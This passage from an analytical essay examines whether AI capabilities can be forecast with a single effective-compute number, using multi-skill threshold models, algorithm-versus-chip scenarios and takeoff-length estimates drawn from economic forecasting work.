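| Thresholds for the two skills | 6% of tasks | 20% | 50% | 100% | From 20% to 100% |
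|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincide | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 OOMs |
| Independent | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 OOMs |
| Independent, one skill half as fast | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 OOMs |

These takeoffs last about 6, 4 and 11 years at half an OOM a year, the average in Davidson's simplest calculation. The spread of thresholds for the faster skill is the same in all three, so a forecaster who knew exactly how widely tasks vary in each skill would still not know how long takeoff lasts.

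Variety among tasks can therefore narrow the gap as well as widen it. If every task needed eight independent skills instead of two, the gap would be only 0.7 OOMs, because AI could do very little until nearly all its skills were strong. Davidson's wider gap is the right correction if different tasks rely on different skills and some of those skills arrive much later than others. If half the tasks need one skill, the other half need another, and the thresholds for the second skill are all two OOMs higher, the gap grows from 3.2 to 4.4 OOMs.

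One distribution can represent every row of the table if the slower skill always improves half as fast, because the modeller can spread that skill's thresholds over eight OOMs. But if the skill is slow because developers neglect it, they can speed it up. Suppose they start training it at full speed once AI can do half the tasks. The remaining half then takes two OOMs instead of four, and the whole gap falls from 5.5 OOMs to 3.5, so the distribution that was accurate until developers changed their training is now wrong.

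*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates developers who can invest separately in six dimensions of an AI system, including coding, reasoning, factual knowledge and the use of tools over many steps. They might buy code-specific data to improve coding, or use reinforcement learning on records of completed tasks to improve tool use. The simulation doesn't assume that the dimensions are statistically independent, which is sensible because better reasoning probably helps with coding too. Developers have an obvious reason to invest in a skill that holds back many valuable tasks, so the gap of 5.5 OOMs is probably too pessimistic where they know how to train the slow skill, and more plausible where nobody yet knows how to train it well.

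A lagging skill may not show up in the record of automation so far. In the slow-skill case, the share of tasks automated is t^2/32 until it reaches 50%. Two equally fast skills with thresholds spread over 5.7 OOMs would produce the same curve up to that point. A forecaster who assumed equal skills would expect the second half of the tasks to take another 1.7 OOMs, when it would take four. More measurements of the total share wouldn't correct this error, however precise they were, so the forecaster would have to measure the two skills separately.

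Longer running times raise a similar problem. *GATE* treats extra inference as equivalent to 2.5 OOMs of training for every task, although Epoch AI notes in the same paper that combining many attempts works especially well when a program can verify the answers. Suppose again that thresholds lie evenly across four OOMs. If extra inference lowers all of them by 2.5 OOMs, full automation comes sooner and the gap between 20% and full automation remains 3.2 OOMs. If it helps with only half the tasks, 20% automation comes 1.7 OOMs sooner but full automation comes no sooner, so the gap grows to 4.9 OOMs. A modeller could build this uneven effect into a fixed distribution of thresholds if developers had always used inference to the same extent, but reasoning models changed that extent within a few years.

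### One skill that follows algorithms and another that follows chips

The difference between chips and algorithms matters most for predictions about what happens when one of them stops growing. Suppose again that every task needs two independent skills, but that one improves only with better algorithms and the other only with more physical compute. The thresholds for each lie evenly across four OOMs. If algorithms have improved by a OOMs and compute has grown by q OOMs, the automated share is

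x = (a/4) × (q/4)

as long as neither a nor q exceeds four. If both have always grown at the same rate, a forecaster who sees only their sum will find that

x = (a + q)^2/64

fits the record perfectly. The forecaster has no reason to suspect a second skill.

At the midpoint, a and q are both two, and AI can do 25% of tasks. If compute then stops growing while algorithms improve by four more OOMs, the sum reaches eight and the forecaster's formula gives full automation. But the skill that depends on algorithms is complete after the first two of those OOMs, and the other skill doesn't improve, so AI can do only 50% of tasks.

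| Further progress in algorithms alone | Single number | Two skills, each with its own input | Two skills, each with a mixture of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 OOM | 39% | 38% | 39% |
| 2 OOMs | 56% | 50% | 55% |
| 3 OOMs | 77% | 50% | 69% |
| 4 OOMs | 100% | 50% | 75% |

Any real skill probably depends on both inputs. In the last column, algorithms have a weight of three quarters in one skill and one quarter in the other, and physical compute has the remaining weight. With these weights, four OOMs of better algorithms raise the share to 75%, and it takes eight to reach 100%. The single number is exactly right only when the two inputs have equal weight in both skills.

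The forecaster's error is small at first. Where the formula for two separate inputs applies, the error equals (a − q)^2/64, so an imbalance of one OOM between algorithms and compute makes the forecast too high by about 1.6 percentage points, and an imbalance of two OOMs by about six. Most of the final error comes after one skill is complete and further progress in algorithms has nothing left to improve. The single number is therefore reliable for small departures from past trends, such as a year in which algorithms improve somewhat faster than usual, but much less reliable for a long period in which only one input grows.

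A limit on chips gives a less extreme test. Suppose that algorithms and compute each grow by half an OOM a year, so that full automation is four years away from the midpoint. If a shortage or a regulation halves the growth of compute but not of algorithms, full automation is 5.3 years away in the single-number model and eight years away with two separate skills. The shares after four years are almost the same, at 77% and 75%, so the single-number forecast would look accurate for most of the period and then miss the date of full automation by almost three years.

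The limit might instead slow algorithms as well, as in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, where researchers need compute for experiments. If algorithms and compute both grow half as fast in the example, they stay in balance, and both methods put full automation eight years away. The single number can therefore handle even a severe general slowdown, but it gives wrong results when the slowdown changes the ratio of algorithms to compute.

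### Conclusions that depend on how AI reached its current share

The last tasks matter just as much when several numbers replace the single one. With unlimited AI labour, the limit on output is 1/(1−x)^(1/(1−s)), which depends only on the automated share x and the elasticity of substitution s, not on how AI reached that share. If people still do 10% of tasks, they limit output equally whether those tasks are at the top of one scale or all require a skill that AI lacks. Korinek and Suh's condition for scarce labour, which compares the capital stock with x/(1−x), is also unaffected.

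Replacing the single number with several skills can make the last tasks even more important. In the earlier example with a slow skill, going from 90% to 100% automation takes 0.8 OOMs, compared with 0.4 when the thresholds coincide and 0.2 when they are independent and both skills improve at the same pace. The remaining tasks also all make heavy demands on the slow skill, which a single threshold distribution can't show because it gives only the number of tasks left to people.

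The kind of task automated matters for individual workers. Mertens and colleagues point out that automating some of a job's tasks may raise or lower wages, depending on the expertise those tasks require and how they fit into the rest of the job. Many jobs combine text with physical or interpersonal work that language models do less well. Korinek and Suh's result for average wages assumes that workers can move freely to any task that still needs people. That assumption is harder to believe if all the remaining tasks require the same unusual skill.

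Early milestones depend much more on the structure of skills than full automation does. In the earlier example, full automation needs four OOMs whether the thresholds coincide or are independent. But AI reaches 6% of tasks, Davidson's "wake-up" level, at 0.2 OOMs if the thresholds coincide and at 1.0 if they are independent. At half an OOM a year, independent thresholds delay the investment boom by about a year and a half.

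Estimates of takeoff length could be wrong for the same reason, and in either direction. Davidson's best guess of four orders of magnitude might be a reasonable average of the opposing effects, but the uncertainty remains. A forecaster has to decide how many skills tasks require and how evenly those skills improve before choosing between the small gap estimated from brain sizes and the larger one estimated from language tests.

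*Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) argues that a single scale of automation is "analytically convenient" but obscures differences in what robots can be used for. It represents a robot's abilities in four dimensions, including dexterity, reliability and the combined use of touch and vision. A robot that is 99% reliable but can't handle soft objects has very different economic uses from one that handles them but fails 10% of the time. A cheap way to make robots more reliable would let the first robot do more work, but it still couldn't sew a shirt.

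Replacing the single number most weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion, in which software by definition improves while the stock of chips stays fixed. When the example with separate inputs is applied to AI research, better algorithms alone take AI to 50% of research tasks. With an elasticity of 2/3, the people doing the other half limit research output to eight times its original level, however many AI researchers the developer can run. If improvements keep getting harder to find, progress must eventually slow. In the single-number version, AI reaches full automation, and human labor no longer limits research. In Tadepalli's terms, the capability condition fails in the example with two skills, even if efficiency keeps improving fast enough. Only 7% of his simulations combine fast enough efficiency growth with a failure of the capability condition, but he assumes that, without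 new chips, software would keep adding to capability as fast as it has in the past.

Even with a fixed stock of chips, the largest training run can still grow. In 2023, Davidson estimated in the summary for Open Philanthropy that developers could increase the fraction of the world's AI chips used for the largest run by three to four OOMs, and that this would shrink to one or two OOMs by 2030. In the example, two OOMs would be just enough to complete the second skill. Such a run would leave fewer chips for experiments and for running AI researchers, and a single company couldn't use the world's whole supply. But a developer that already had enough compute for the hardest chip-dependent tasks could reach full automation with better software alone. In the example, the single number would then give the correct date for full automation.

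### The case for keeping one number

Defenders of the single number mostly accept that it leaves things out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a section headed "AI capabilities cannot be fully described by a single number", but it argues that its scores predict benchmark results well and leaves versions with several dimensions to future work. Epoch AI describes effective compute in *GATE* as a "tractable way to capture the key determinants of AI capabilities" and says that "few factors rival compute, duly adjusted for software improvements, in predictive power".

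Including several skills could make a model like GATE much harder to solve, because its planner has to choose the best plan for every future year. The planner would also have to decide how much to train each skill, and the best choice this year would depend on which skills would limit automation later. Given the measurements available, Epoch AI calls even a separate category for physical tasks "computationally costly and highly speculative".

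Data are also scarce for cognitive skills. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates benchmark questions by how much they demand of eight capabilities, such as language, memory for facts and social cognition. No question demands level 5 of any capability, and few demand level 4. Every question requires language, but 97% require only level 1 or 2, so it is hard to measure a system's language ability above level 2. A forecaster who wanted a separate threshold for each capability would therefore have the least evidence about the hardest tasks, which matter most for takeoff.

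Adding dimensions also makes overfitting easier. A model with dozens of inputs could match almost any history, including accidents that won't recur, and still forecast badly. Epoch AI's automation curve has three inputs: the initial share, the compute for full automation and the width of the slope. With several skills, a modeller needs, for each skill, a lower threshold, an upper threshold and a weight for algorithms against chips, and, for each pair of skills, a measure of how closely their requirements go together. That makes seven numbers for two skills and 75 for ten.

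Statistical evidence partly supports defenders of the single number. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores across about a dozen benchmarks. In a standard comparison with components from random data, only this one is larger than chance would produce. The paper uses a snapshot of frontier systems, so the gap between old and new models probably contributes less to its result than to results from long historical samples.

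*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests a reason for this pattern. Tests of people usually reveal several distinct abilities, but language models all begin by learning to predict Internet text, and the paper hypothesises that this shared objective dominates their results. It tests the idea on questions from five subjects in MMLU, a test of knowledge. The explanation is plausible for language models trained mainly to predict text. It is weaker for systems trained heavily with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and it doesn't apply to robots. Mertens and colleagues draw a similar practical conclusion from a broader sample of text-based work, and advise governments to prepare for widespread improvement rather than automation of a few narrow activities.

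But one dominant component doesn't show that one input drives every skill. In the example with algorithms and chips, the two skills depend on entirely different inputs, yet they would correlate perfectly in any record where both inputs had grown together. Leading developers have increased both at once. A forecaster should therefore expect a high correlation whether or not the single number is valid, and the correlation gives little information about what would happen if chips stopped growing.

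The argument from simplicity is also weaker than it appears. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, so forecasters have been willing to add detail elsewhere, often with inputs that nobody has measured well. Leaving out a second skill is also speculative, because it assumes that algorithms and chips contribute to every skill in the same proportion and that developers never change their priorities.

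A second number can also be useful before anyone measures it well. Tadepalli's inputs for efficiency are very uncertain. When his simulations are ranked by the speed of efficiency progress, an explosion occurs in 85% of the fastest fifth and none of the slowest fifth. His model therefore can't settle whether an explosion will happen, but it shows which measurement would help most. Modellers could use a second skill in the same way, by rerunning a forecast with different assumptions about the balance of inputs and checking whether its conclusion changes. They wouldn't need to know the right values to find forecasts that hold only if chips and algorithms grow in step.

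Researchers could test whether a single number adequately describes AI capabilities by comparing systems that reached the same effective compute in different ways. They would train one system with older algorithms and many chips, and another with newer algorithms and fewer chips, then give both the same wide range of tasks. If the two succeeded and failed on the same tasks, apart from chance, the result would support using a single number. If the larger system did better on some kinds of work and the newer one on others, researchers could use the differences to estimate how much each skill depends on each input. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's comparison of model families and Mertens and colleagues' comparison of large and small models come close to this design, but neither holds effective compute fixed while changing how developers reached it.
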